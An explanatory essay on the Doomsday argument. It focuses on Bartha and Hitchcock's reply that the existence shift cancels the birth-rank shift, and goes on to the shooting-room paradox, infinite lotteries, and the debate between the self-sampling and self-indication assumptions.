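# Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock's Answer to the Doomsday Argument

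## What does the Doomsday argument claim, and what does it assume?

The Doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long the human species will last. It starts from your place in the sequence of all human births and concludes that humanity is more likely to end early than the ordinary evidence about wars, plagues and asteroids would suggest. In *No One Knows the Date or the Hour* (1999), the philosophers Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock granted the argument more than some critics do. They agreed that being alive at this point in history favours an early end, once you take it as given that we exist. But they held that our existing at all favours a late end, and that in simple cases the two effects cancel.

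According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, in his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the cosmologist Brandon Carter found the argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie heard rumours of it from the physicist Frank Tipler and set it out in print in 1989. In *The end is nigh* (1996), Leslie explained the idea to newspaper readers roughly as follows. About one in ten of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. If the species dies out in the next century, you and I will have had a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it fills the galaxy, we may turn out to belong to a group that makes up less than one in ten million of all humans. Leslie thought we should be reluctant to believe we are that exceptional when we could so easily be ordinary.

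### From numbered balls to birth ranks

The usual way to make "reluctant" precise is an example with two urns that look alike. One holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn and draw one ball at random. It is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the draw is 100,000 times as likely if the urn is the small one. Your confidence that you chose the small urn should rise from 50% to 99.999%.

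Drawing 7 supports whichever hypothesis makes that draw more likely. It does not matter whether 7 is an "early" or "untypical" number, though Leslie often wrote as if it did. In *Apocalypse Not Just Now*, a 1999 review of Leslie's book for the London Review of Books, Greenberg pointed out that drawing number 20 from an urn that holds either 20 or 40 items favours the smaller total, even though 20 is in the middle of the range from 1 to 40.

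The Doomsday argument replaces the balls with people. Your birth rank is your position in the sequence of all humans ever born, and for people alive today it is around 60 billion. In Bostrom's example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion (the short hypothesis) or 200 trillion (the long hypothesis).

The tool for weighing them is Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. You begin with a prior probability for each hypothesis, which is your degree of belief before you take the evidence into account. You multiply each prior by the probability of the evidence on that hypothesis. Then you rescale the results so that they add up to one, and what you have is the posterior probability. With $S$ for the short hypothesis, $L$ for the long one and $R$ for your birth rank:

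$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(R \mid S)\,P(S) + P(R \mid L)\,P(L)}$$

Suppose that the ordinary evidence about nuclear war, germ warfare and the rest leads you to give the short hypothesis 5% and the long one 95%. If every birth rank is equally likely to be yours, then $P(R \mid S)$ is one in 200 billion and $P(R \mid L)$ is one in 200 trillion. The first is a thousand times the second, so you can divide both through and get

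$$P(S \mid R) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/1000} \approx 0.98$$

The risk has risen from 5% to 98% without anyone learning anything new about bombs or viruses. This increase in the probability of the short hypothesis is the birth-rank shift.

### How much the result depends on the prior

The argument multiplies the odds on the short hypothesis by 1,000, because the long total is 1,000 times the short one. The final probability still depends on the prior. With a 5% prior, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 1,000 to 19. A prior of one in a thousand becomes about 50%, and a prior of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand. The physicist Ken Olum (2000) likewise writes in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that you finish close to certain of a short future unless your prior was around one in a thousand or lower.

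Leslie's own numbers were much milder than the textbook example. He first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% after reflecting on the argument, which multiplies the odds by about 13. He also denied that the argument makes extinction inevitable. The prior depends on what people do about the dangers, so disarmament or a watch for asteroids can lower the final probability, and Leslie hoped the argument would frighten people into taking such steps.

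The argument is about the number of births, so it bears only indirectly on how many years remain. On the short hypothesis, about 140 billion people are yet to be born. Bostrom considers a world population that levels out at 12 billion, with people living 80 years. There would then be 150 million births a year, and the remaining births would take a little over nine centuries. With a much smaller population, they could take far longer. For this reason Carter (2011), in *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, prefers the name "finitude argument". Carter reckons that if the population stayed near its present level until a sudden end, the end would probably come within a century or so, but a slow decline over a much longer time would fit the reasoning just as well.

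The 98% also depends a good deal on considering only two hypotheses. In *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries the calculation with every total from 1 to $10^{100}$, all equally likely at the start. After you take your birth rank $r$ into account, each total $k$ that is at least as large as $r$ has a probability proportional to $1/k$. Any such total is therefore a thousand times more probable than one a thousand times larger. But there are vastly more large totals than small ones. A total of exactly 100 billion is about as probable as one between 100 trillion and 100 trillion plus 1,000, and most of the probability falls on enormous totals.

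This only partly defuses the argument. Bostrom thinks a flat prior of this kind misrepresents what people believe, since a total between 100 and 500 billion is surely far more probable than one in an equally wide band starting at $10^{20}$. Schwarz also describes a case with only two hypotheses. We have built a device that will either kill everyone or secure our survival for millions of years, depending on whether some unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even or odd. The two possibilities seem equally likely. But by Doomsday reasoning, your early birth rank should make you almost sure that the device will kill everyone. That looks absurd, and objections about the number of hypotheses don't apply here.

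### Gott's version

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a different argument in 1993. Gott assumes that we are observing humanity at a random moment in its lifetime. There is then a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of that lifetime, in which case humanity's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. With a past of 200,000 years, that gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott's argument uses no prior probability, which Bostrom considers its fatal flaw. Someone involved in a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight, for example, should not forecast the monument's future from its age. We also know a lot about the threats to humanity, and only the Carter-Leslie version lets us take that knowledge into account.

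### Two quick objections

People who encounter the Carter-Leslie argument tend to feel that it must contain some simple mistake. Bostrom claims to have heard more than a hundred proposals for what the mistake is, many of them incompatible with one another. He discusses some of them in another chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*.

One objection, made by Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver in 1998, is that you are a sample of one, and a single observation is too little to change a sensible person's beliefs much. They accepted the result for the two urns but thought that so large a shift could arise only with an artificially short list of hypotheses. Bostrom replies that the length of the list is irrelevant. Any hypothesis with a prior above zero can become almost certain after one observation, provided that its rivals make the observation improbable enough. For example, if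 you found out that your birth rank was 200 billion, you would rule out every hypothesis on which fewer people than that ever live, however many such hypotheses you had been considering.

The other objection is that a Cro-Magnon could have reasoned in the same way tens of thousands of years ago and would have been badly wrong. Bostrom agrees but denies that this matters, because any probabilistic method will mislead some of the people who use it. If every human who ever lives guesses "I am not among the first tenth of all humans", nine in ten will be right, and the Cro-Magnons are among the tenth who are wrong. This seems a fair answer, although, as Bostrom acknowledges, a high overall success rate does not rule out a better method.

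### Where the self-sampling assumption comes in

Bostrom thinks that the argument ultimately fails, but for a more fundamental reason than these. The two fractions, one in 200 billion and one in 200 trillion, come from treating your birth rank as if it were the number on a ball drawn at random from an urn, not from Bayes's theorem or any fact about asteroids. If you thought instead that you were bound to have the rank you have, however many people came later, you would set $P(R \mid S)$ and $P(R \mid L)$ both to one, and applying the theorem would leave your prior unchanged.

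The self-sampling assumption (SSA) justifies the fractions. In Bostrom's formulation, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who ever actually exist. If that class consists of all humans, past and future, then on the short hypothesis you have one chance in 200 billion of being any particular one of them.

The Self-Sampling Assumption can apply whenever you don't know which observer you are, even if no lottery assigned souls to bodies. In Bostrom's simplest case, the world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You wake in one of the cells and cannot see its outside colour. Most people agree that you should be 90% confident that it is blue, even if the prisoners have been in their cells since the beginning of the universe.

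The dungeon always has a hundred prisoners, whereas the Doomsday argument is about how many humans there will be, so Bostrom adds a case where the number varies. A machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to create one man with a black beard or two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You are one of its creations, and you discover that your beard is black. By SSA, the probability of this was 1 if the machine made one man and 1/2 if it made two. Your confidence that you are alone should therefore rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The Doomsday argument is very similar, with birth ranks in place of beard colors and totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans in place of one and two men.

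Bostrom adds that the analogy with the urns may not be close enough. A gambler who draws ball 7 might insist that the chance of drawing it was the same for both urns. We can correct him by asking what he would have said a minute earlier, with the ball in his hand and his eyes shut. It is much harder to describe a situation in which you know everything you now know about the dangers facing humanity but not your place in the order of births. Bostrom looks for such a situation without finding one, and leaves this as an unresolved problem for anyone not already inclined to accept the argument.

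The argument also depends on who belongs in the reference class. Rocks do not, but chimpanzees, Neanderthals and our own remote descendants are hard to place. The choice seldom matters when every hypothesis gives the same number of observers, but the Doomsday argument's hypotheses give different numbers, and the answer changes with the class. Leslie thought you may count descendants with three arms or godlike intelligence as human, or leave them out, depending on whose future you want to know about. But narrowing the class also narrows the conclusion. If you count only two-armed people, an early "doom" might mean only that our descendants grew another arm.

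Greenberg found that the Doomsday calculation also depends on an easily missed assumption that you would have been among the 200 billion. Suppose an urn holds either a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100, or only ten, chosen at random from that hundred. You draw number 3. This draw is no evidence about how many balls the urn holds, because ball 3 might not have been among the ten, and its chance of being drawn is one in a hundred either way. The contrary idea, which Bostrom named the self-indication assumption (SIA), is that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number.

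## How do Bartha and Hitchcock answer it?

Bartha and Hitchcock accept the birth-rank shift but think that Carter and Leslie should first have considered what you can conclude from existing at all. If 200 trillion humans will live, there are a thousand times as many places in the order of births for you to fill as there are if only 200 billion will. Your existence therefore favours the long hypothesis by a factor of 1,000, an update called the existence shift. The philosopher Dennis Dieks had suggested much the same reply in 1992, and Bartha and Hitchcock reached it independently.

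Monton (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, describes the reply as two shifts that cancel each other out. With the usual numbers, you start with odds of 5 to 95 on the short hypothesis. Taking your existence into account multiplies the long side by 1,000, so the odds become 5 to 95,000, and the risk of an early end falls to about 0.005%. Then you take your birth rank into account. It is 1,000 times as probable on the short hypothesis, so the odds become 5,000 to 95,000, and the risk returns to the 5% you estimated by considering wars and germs.

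The same thing happens with any list of hypotheses. Suppose that there are $M$ possible people and that each is equally likely to be among those who actually live. Let $H_N$ be the hypothesis that $N$ people live, $E$ the fact that you are one of them, and $R$ your birth rank. Then $P(E \mid H_N)$ is $N/M$, and $P(R \mid E, H_N)$ is $1/N$ for every total large enough to include your rank. So

$$P(H_N \mid E, R) \;\propto\; \frac{N}{M} \times \frac{1}{N} \times P(H_N) \;=\; \frac{P(H_N)}{M}$$

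Since $M$ is the same for every hypothesis, it cancels out, and you keep the relative probabilities you started with. Your birth rank only rules out totals smaller than itself. In Schwarz's case of the device that will either kill everyone or save us for millions of years, if you started out thinking the two outcomes equally likely, you should still think so after learning your birth rank.

A note in Bostrom's online *Anthropic Preprint Archive* calls this the "disembodied souls approach", as if possible people were souls that might or might not get a body. Bartha and Hitchcock and their critics disagree mainly about whether it is reasonable to think this way.

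William Eckhardt instead rejects the birth-rank shift, arguing that your place in history, unlike a ball drawn from an urn, was not picked at random. Franceschi (2002), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, groups Eckhardt with George Sowers and Elliott Sober and treats their view as the main rival to Carter and Leslie's. Eckhardt's reply and Bartha and Hitchcock's both leave you with a 5% risk. But Bartha and Hitchcock's also implies that someone who knew that they existed and had no idea of their birth rank should be almost certain that humanity has a long future.

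### Evidence you have always had

It is odd to treat your own existence as new evidence, because nobody ever finds out that they exist. If you are already certain of something, its probability for you is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so updating on it with Bayes's theorem leaves the probabilities of the hypotheses unchanged.

Philosophers of science call this the problem of old evidence, and it also arises outside the Doomsday argument. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for half a century when Einstein explained it with general relativity. Physicists took the anomaly as strong support for the theory, although they were already certain of it.

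Bartha and Hitchcock take what they call a hypothetical approach, which means asking how probable the evidence would be on each hypothesis if you did not already have it. For the Doomsday argument, you keep everything you know about bombs and asteroids, set aside your knowledge that you exist, and ask how likely you would be to exist on each hypothesis.

Carter and Leslie can hardly object to this sort of exercise, because they ask you to set aside your birth rank, which is also old evidence. But your existence is harder to set aside, since you can't imagine waking up unsure whether you exist. The hypothetical approach also doesn't supply any probabilities, so to get the factor of 1,000, you have to add something like the pool of $M$ possible people.

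### When there is no largest possible number

Bartha and Hitchcock claim the cancellation only for "simple cases" and suggest that more complex ones require a different theory of probability. A problem might arise, for example, if there is no upper limit on how many people could live. The pool of possible people is then infinite, and we would like you to be equally likely to occupy any place in it.

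The standard theory does not allow this. Its rule of countable additivity says that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. You must have some place, so the probabilities of the places must add up to 1. But if each place has probability zero, they add up to zero, and if each has the same positive probability, however small, they add up to infinity. So you have to put nearly all the probability on some finite set of places. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti thought this was a good reason to give up the rule. He thought that if a lottery has one ticket for every positive whole number and you know nothing about how the winner is chosen, you may regard all the tickets as equally likely to win.

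The existence shift can also fail on its own. Suppose that a total of 10 people has probability 1/2, a total of 100 has 1/4, a total of 1,000 has 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each probability by its total gives 5, 25, 125 and so on. Their sum is infinite, so you can't rescale them to add up to one. This happens whenever the expected number of people is infinite.

### The shooting room

Leslie invented a game to illustrate the Doomsday argument for a population that grows by a constant factor, in which a large share of all the people who ever live belong to the last generation. In *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999), Bartha and Hitchcock use this game to work out what happens when the number of people has no limit.

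An executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. On a double six, the person dies and the game is over. Otherwise the person leaves unharmed and nine new people come in for the next roll, then ninety, then nine hundred, until a double six kills everyone in the room. The supply of people is infinite, and the game will end with probability 1. When it does, 90% of those who entered will have died (or 100%, if the first roll is a double six). Yet each person who enters faces only one roll, with a 1 in 36 chance of death.

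So far this is consistent, because a chance and a frequency can differ when the rule for stopping depends on the results. Bartha and Hitchcock compare this to drug trials in which doctors, for ethical reasons, continue treatments that seem to be working and stop the others.

The harder puzzle is about what to believe. George is in the room, waiting for the roll. He knows the chance of a double six, so he should give his own death a probability of 1/36. His mother, Tracy, knows that he took part and then hears that the game has ended. She reasons that 90% of the players died and that she knows nothing special about George, so she gives his death a probability of 0.9. But the only thing she knows that George doesn't is that the game has ended, and both were already certain it would.

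In Eckhardt's version, the players lose money rather than their lives. He thinks you should not consider yourself a typical player until the game is over. Before that, you have only about a 3% chance of belonging to the losing majority. McCutcheon (2018), in *Unbounded expectations and the Shooting Room*, objects that this does not resolve the paradox, because a player who is certain that the game will end, and who knows that she will then think she has probably lost, has no good reason to be so confident now.

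### Why ordinary probability gives 1/36 to both

Bartha and Hitchcock suppose that everyone has a secret draft number and that the executioner calls people in numerical order. Number 1 goes first, then numbers 2 to 10, then 11 to 100. George and Tracy start with the same beliefs about George's number, and both assume that it doesn't depend on the dice.

Let $q_n$ be their probability that George's number puts him in the $n$th group. He enters with that group only if the first $n-1$ rolls have all spared people, which has probability $(35/36)^{n-1}$, and he then dies with probability 1/36. So, in a shortened form of Bartha and Hitchcock's proof:

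$$P(\text{dies} \mid \text{enters}) = \frac{\sum_n q_n (35/36)^{n-1} \times \frac{1}{36}}{\sum_n q_n (35/36)^{n-1}} = \frac{1}{36}$$

The result is 1/36 whatever the values of $q_n$. Because the game ends with probability 1, hearing that it has ended makes no difference, so Tracy should also say 1/36.

She was wrong to think that she knew nothing special about George. Under countable additivity, she must think that he probably has an early number. Suppose she gives probability 1/2 to number 1, 1/4 to number 2, 1/8 to number 3 and so on. If she heard that the game had lasted exactly three rounds, she would know that 90 of the 100 players had died. But she would give a probability of only about one in a thousand that George was among those 90, because he would almost certainly have gone in earlier.

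This answer is consistent, but Bartha and Hitchcock are not satisfied with it. Neither George nor Tracy has any reason to think that his number is low.

### How both of them can be right

To see what happens when all numbers are equally likely, Bartha and Hitchcock consider a game with a maximum number of rounds. If no double six has come up by the last round, everyone in the room goes free. The population can then be finite, and George can have the same chance of getting any number.

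A limit of three rounds is enough to show the effect. Imagine 46,656 such games, in which the dice fall in exactly the expected proportions:

| Round | Games that reach it | People per game | Total entrants | Deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 46,656 | 1 | 46,656 | 1,296 |
| 2 | 45,360 | 9 | 408,240 | 11,340 |
| 3 | 44,100 | 90 | 3,969,000 | 110,250 |
| All | | | 4,423,896 | 122,886 |

One in 36 entrants dies, as George expects. But 42,875 of the games never produce a double six, and each has the full 100 players, so together they account for about 97% of all entrants. Only 136,396 people play in a game that ends with a double six, and 90% of them die. So when Tracy hears that George's game ended this way, she is right to raise her probability that he dies from 1/36 to 0.9.

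The effect is much larger with more rounds. If the limit is 200 rounds, the probability of a double six before then is 99.6%. Yet once you know that George was called, the probability that his game ended with a double six is only about 3%, and it approaches 5/162 as the limit rises. This is because almost everyone who could enter would do so in the last rounds, so if George was called, the game probably lasted that long. The figures are consistent, since 5/162 times 0.9 is exactly 1/36.

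Bartha and Hitchcock then carry these values over to the game without a limit. In that game, a person is equally likely to have any of infinitely many numbers, so their chance of being called in any finite number of rounds is zero or not well defined. The usual way to calculate a conditional probability is to divide by the probability of the condition, which doesn't work here. The "measurably challenged sets" of their title are conditions of this kind.

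Bartha and Hitchcock offer the analogy of a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a square board. The chance that it lands exactly on the horizontal line across the middle is zero. But if it does land there, it seems obvious that the chance it is on the left half of the line is 1/2. You can justify this by replacing the line with a thin strip. The chance of hitting the strip isn't zero, so you can divide the chance of hitting its left half by the chance of hitting the whole strip. The result stays 1/2 as the strip gets thinner.

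For the shooting room, they do something similar with non-standard analysis, which extends the ordinary rules of arithmetic to infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. They give each draft number the same infinitely small probability and set the limit at an infinitely large number of rounds. The algebra of the finite game still works, and its answers differ from 1/36, 0.9 and 5/162 by at most an infinitely small amount. They then translate the result back into a game with no infinitely late rounds. The final probabilities are ordinary numbers, but they break countable additivity because, given that George was called, each particular finite length of game has probability zero, while the probability that the game has some finite length is 5/162.

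### What George's call has to do with our existence

When George learns that he has been called, he should think a long game more likely than before, because a long game calls more people. This increase in probability is the existence shift. If he then learned which round he was in, he would know something like his birth rank.

All of this depends on George's draft number being independent of the dice. Bartha and Hitchcock point out that the executioner could roll all the dice in advance and then rig the numbers so that George was certain to take part. They consider this version particularly relevant to the Doomsday argument. In it, George would learn nothing about the length of the game from being called. If the executioner also gave him a random place among the players, his chance of dying would be about 90%, which is the sort of conclusion Leslie draws about humanity. To choose between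 Leslie's view and Bartha and Hitchcock's, you have to decide whether you are like a George who might never have been called or one who would have been called however few people played.

Leslie thought that George's prospects depended on whether the dice were deterministic. If they were, George should expect disaster, because most people in his situation meet with disaster. Bartha and Hitchcock reply that even if the laws of physics fix every roll in advance, George does not know that they have fixed a double six.

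### McCutcheon's objections

McCutcheon attacks both of Bartha and Hitchcock's solutions. The first draft of *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* uses a betting argument against the countably additive one. All the potential players have the same information, so presumably they should have the same beliefs about their own numbers. If each gives probability 1/2 to having number 1, then ten of them would each think it fair to bet a dollar at even odds on having it. At most one can win, so the group is certain to lose at least eight dollars. This is a good argument against a shared bias towards early numbers, but Bartha and Hitchcock had already identified that bias as the solution's weakness.

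The objection to the uniform solution is more serious. George has a 35/36 chance of surviving, and the next roll has a 1/36 chance of being a double six, so the probability that he survives and the very next group dies should be 35/1,296, or about 2.7%. But George has a 1/36 chance of being in the last, doomed group, and the group before it is only a tenth the size, so Bartha and Hitchcock seem committed to a 1/360 chance that he is in that earlier group. McCutcheon asks why they trust the dice for George's own roll but not for the next one.

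In a game with a limit, the explanation is simple. If George enters such a game, he has a probability of about 314/350 of being in the last permitted round, so there can be a next roll only in the remaining 36/350 of cases, and 36/350 times 35/1,296 is 1/360. But the original game has no last permitted round. If George survives, another group always enters and faces a 1/36 chance of death. So the explanation doesn't apply there, and McCutcheon's objection succeeds against the unlimited game.

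The figure of 5/162 has the same problem. Suppose George learns that he is in round 5. The remaining rolls are ordinary rolls of fair dice, so he should be certain that the game will end eventually. The same would be true if he learned that he was in round 6, or round 6 million. Yet as long as he doesn't know his round, he is supposed to think that the game will probably go on forever. It is hard to see how he can rationally believe this when he knows that learning his round, whichever it is, would make him certain of the opposite.

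People still disagree about whether the unlimited game should behave like a very long limited one. In *Snake Eyes Cross Examination*, Reeves and Ivanhoe (2023) answer questions from a mathematician they had hired to settle a prediction market on a version of the puzzle. The first question was why anyone should expect the infinite game to behave like the limit of finite ones.

McCutcheon thinks the paradox comes from the infinite expected number of players. In a variant called the Brutal Room, players survive only on a double six, and the groups grow as before. Most games end on the first roll, and the expected number of players is 35/26, or about 1.3. Here a player can assign a probability of 1/36 to surviving before the roll, and the same on average after the game, without breaking countable additivity. So the infinite case gives us no reason to doubt the cancellation for totals of 200 billion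 and 200 trillion, where the expected number of people is finite.

### Bartha's later view

Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, returned to infinite lotteries and preferred a solution without infinitely small probabilities. De Finetti had given every ticket a probability of zero. Someone who believed this would be willing to promise, for nothing, to pay a dollar on each ticket if it won. One ticket must win, so they would certainly lose a dollar. Bartha avoids this by denying that you need any degree of belief that ticket 7 will win. You need only regard tickets 7 and 12 as equally likely, so that you would exchange a bet on one for a bet on the other.

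The philosopher Colin Howson was less willing to allow such lotteries. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (Howson 2014) argues that anyone who gives up countable additivity must also stop treating the usual method of updating on evidence as a general rule. That is awkward for Bartha and Hitchcock, whose account of Tracy is about updating on evidence. *Beyond Finite Additivity* (Howson 2019) defends a rule much weaker than countable additivity that still forbids de Finetti's lottery.

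Bartha also discusses a paradox from the philosopher John Norton. In an infinite lottery, tickets 1, 5, 9 and so on seem to have a one in four chance of containing the winner. But you can rearrange the tickets so that these ones fill every odd position, and then their chance seems to be one in two. Bartha concludes that equal chances in an infinite population make sense only relative to a particular ordering. Draft numbers give George and his fellow players such an ordering. Merely possible people have no natural order, so it is unclear what it would mean for infinitely many of them to have an equal chance of existing.

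## Does existing count as evidence that more people will live?

Between Dieks's paper and Bartha and Hitchcock's, the physicists Tomáš Kopf, Pavel Krtouš and Don Page also argued that existing is evidence that more people will live. In a note to *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom credits them with first showing, in 1994, that the two shifts cancel exactly. Bartha and Hitchcock seem to have rediscovered this result on their own. Ken Olum then defended the idea at length, and most later criticism is aimed at his version. All of them would leave you with a 5% risk, but they disagree about why.

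### Two roads

Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, explain the cancellation with two roads, one with 10 houses and the other with 1,000. If you choose one of the 1,010 houses at random, there is a 99% chance that it is on the long road. If you then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house.

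If you instead toss a coin to choose a road and then choose a house on it at random, the setup is the same as the two urns in the Doomsday argument, and getting the seventh house makes it 99% likely that the coin picked the short road.

Kopf and colleagues think the Doomsday argument confuses two prior probabilities. The first is the probability that human history contains $N$ people. The second is the probability that you find yourself in a history containing $N$ people, which they think is already weighted towards long histories, just as a house picked at random from all the houses is more likely to be on a long road. The Doomsday argument correctly adjusts the second prior, but studying risks such as war and disease would give you the first, which needs no adjustment. Kopf and colleagues claim only that you don't need the Doomsday argument if you start from the first, more basic prior,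 not that they have proved it wrong.

Leslie had already rejected this reply because he thought it treated us as disembodied souls. Kopf and colleagues quote his objection but defer discussing it.

### Dieks and the forgotten date

Dieks later tried to do without any assumption about existence. In *The Probability of Doom* (2001), he calls the Doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective". Bayes's theorem relates a prior to a posterior, but it does not settle whether your 5% is the prior or the posterior. Carter and Leslie take it to be the prior. In *Reasoning About the Future* (2005), Dieks argues that ordinary forecasts already take account of the date, because whenever we use them we rely on knowing that we live now, a certain time before the possible disaster.

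To recover the prior, you would have to imagine forgetting the date. You might then be living long after the present dangers had passed, so you should think early extinction much less likely. With the usual numbers, your estimate would fall from 5% to about 0.005%, and learning the date again would bring it back to 5%. Bartha and Hitchcock have the same figures, but they get the 0.005% from a pool of possible people, while Dieks works back to it from an ordinary forecast.

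In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that this is a real difference. He argues that Carter and Leslie's argument is about numbers of people, so Dieks has to weight each hypothesis by its number of observers, which is a form of SIA. This seems right about the 0.005%. Someone who accepted SSA and rejected SIA could say that a person who had forgotten the date should still give the short hypothesis 5%. But Dieks can fairly ask Leslie why anyone should think that our 5% is the estimate of a person who doesn't know when they are living. Nobody makes forecasts in that condition, and Bostrom could not find a convincing example of it.

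### Olum's two experiments

Suppose God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom's reasoning makes heads 99% likely. Olum thinks heads is 50% likely, because you should have been 99% sure of tails before you saw your room number.

To isolate the disagreement, Olum replaces creation with recruitment. You are one of a very large pool of volunteers, and the experimenter uses one of two protocols:

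- In the random protocol, she tosses a coin and draws ten subjects from the pool on heads or a thousand on tails. You are a hundred times as likely to get a place on tails, so if she picks you, you should be 99% sure of tails. When you learn that your room is one of the first ten, you should go back to 50%.
- In the guaranteed protocol, she takes you and nine others on heads, or you and 999 others on tails, and assigns the rooms at random. You knew that you would take part, so you start at 50%. When you learn that your room is one of the first ten, you should be 99% sure of heads.

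Olum expects everyone to agree about both protocols. The dispute is over which one resembles being born. Bartha and Hitchcock posed the same choice when they asked whether the executioner might have rigged George's draft number.

Olum favours the random protocol because it treats all the subjects alike. In the guaranteed protocol, at most nine other people can have been promised a place as you were, since there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, at least 990 subjects must have started without that promise. Nothing in the story of God's coin gives anyone such a privilege. You would have to believe that God was bound to create you however the coin fell, and that he created most of the others only because it landed tails. Your existence doesn't show that you were guaranteed to exist, because a volunteer drawn at random can also see that she is in the experiment.

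Bostrom can reply that SSA doesn't require so much. On his view, your existence counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it unlikely that there would be any observers in your reference class. Here there will be some however the coin lands. He imagines a messenger who picks a possible person at random, checks whether that person exists, and reports back. A report that the person exists would favour a large population. But the messenger could have reported that the person doesn't exist, whereas you could never have learned that you don't exist.

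This reply has an awkward consequence, which Olum also describes. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. If the smaller number is zero, you can be certain of tails. By SIA, your confidence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people created on heads falls, and with ten people it is one in a billion. By SSA, it stays at 50% down to one person and then drops to zero.

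### Preventing a supernova by making plans

Olum's most vivid case against using SSA alone adapts some of Bostrom's examples. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth but not kill everyone. We make a firm plan to colonise space only if it explodes, and the colonies would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand. An explosion would then put us among a tiny fraction of all humans, so by Doomsday reasoning its probability falls from 90% to less than 1%. The same reasoning applies if the star has already exploded, or failed to, and the light hasn't reached us yet. Olum thinks it ridiculous that we could protect ourselves from a supernova in this way. With SIA added, the probability stays at 90%.

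Bostrom denies that the plan would have any strange causal power. Ćirković adds that the probabilities involved are degrees of reasonable confidence, not physical chances, and that they create no paradox like the one that would arise if a time traveller could kill an ancestor. But the result is still odd in practice, because people who believed the calculation would have good reason to cancel their supernova shelters as soon as they had passed the colonisation plan.

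### The presumptuous philosopher

SIA gives sensible answers in these cases because you know that you are early. Bostrom's main objection concerns cases where you don't know this. In his example, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the theory of everything down to two candidates. The cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers according to the first, and a trillion trillion trillion according to the second. Theoretical considerations favour neither, and the physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, arguing that the second theory is a trillion times more likely given the philosopher's own existence, because it implies a trillion times as many observers.

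Nobody in the story knows their birth rank among all observers in the cosmos, so no birth-rank shift cancels the existence shift. Bartha and Hitchcock's reply is open to the same objection.

In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom adds that SIA would make you certain that the universe is infinite, as long as you initially gave that any finite probability. He thinks this is a question for science, and that you can't settle it just by noticing that you exist. He also says that the best thing about SIA is that it cancels the Doomsday argument, so using it as an objection to that argument begs the question. This charge is fair against someone who accepts SIA only because they dislike the argument's conclusion, but less fair to Olum, whose point about treating the subjects equally doesn't assume that the Doomsday argument is wrong.

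Leslie gave a different counterexample. The astronomer L. S. Marochnik suggested that planets form only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the galaxy, and the Sun is close to that distance. Suppose Marochnik had suggested this before anyone knew where the Sun was. Discovering that the Sun was near that distance would seem to be impressive support for the suggestion. But by SIA, you should already have strongly preferred a theory with planets everywhere, because it implies more observers, and the discovery would only cancel that preference. Olum accepts this and admits that it is quite counterintuitive.

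### Olum's way out, and a second philosopher

Olum also accepts that the presumptuous philosopher is right, provided that the two theories were about equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. He points out that if a theory we all accepted implied many universes, some a trillion times larger than others, we would all expect to be in a large one. He thinks we should reason the same way about universes that are merely possible.

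But he suggests that the theories might not start out equally likely. If a stranger promises you \$10 tomorrow for a dollar today, you will probably refuse, which suggests that you put the chance of payment below one in ten. If the stranger promises \$10 million and you still refuse, you must put it below one in ten million. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. The theory with the larger universe would then start out a trillion times less likely, and SIA would make the two theories equally likely.

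Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, find no good reason for such a prior. The simple theories that scientists prefer are those with few independent assumptions, not those with little matter in them. Most cosmologists probably think the cosmos is infinite. The example also assumes that the physicists had good grounds for treating the theories as equally likely.

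They then describe a case that the prior doesn't affect. Physicists have two new theories on which the cosmos is the same size, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher is again sure of the more populous theory. He bets \$10,000 against the physicists' \$1,000 and loses when an experiment favors the less populous one. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading them, so he still gives the less populous theory a probability of only one in a million, and he happily accepts the same bet again.

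You could extend Olum's prior to penalise theories for the number of observers instead of the amount of space, but this would cancel SIA completely, and the Doomsday argument would apply again. I think this is decisive against the proposed prior, though not against SIA. Olum can still accept the second philosopher's reasoning as he accepted the first's. He could add that Bostrom and Ćirković have chosen a story in which the philosopher loses, and that by SIA hardly any philosophers in that position would lose.

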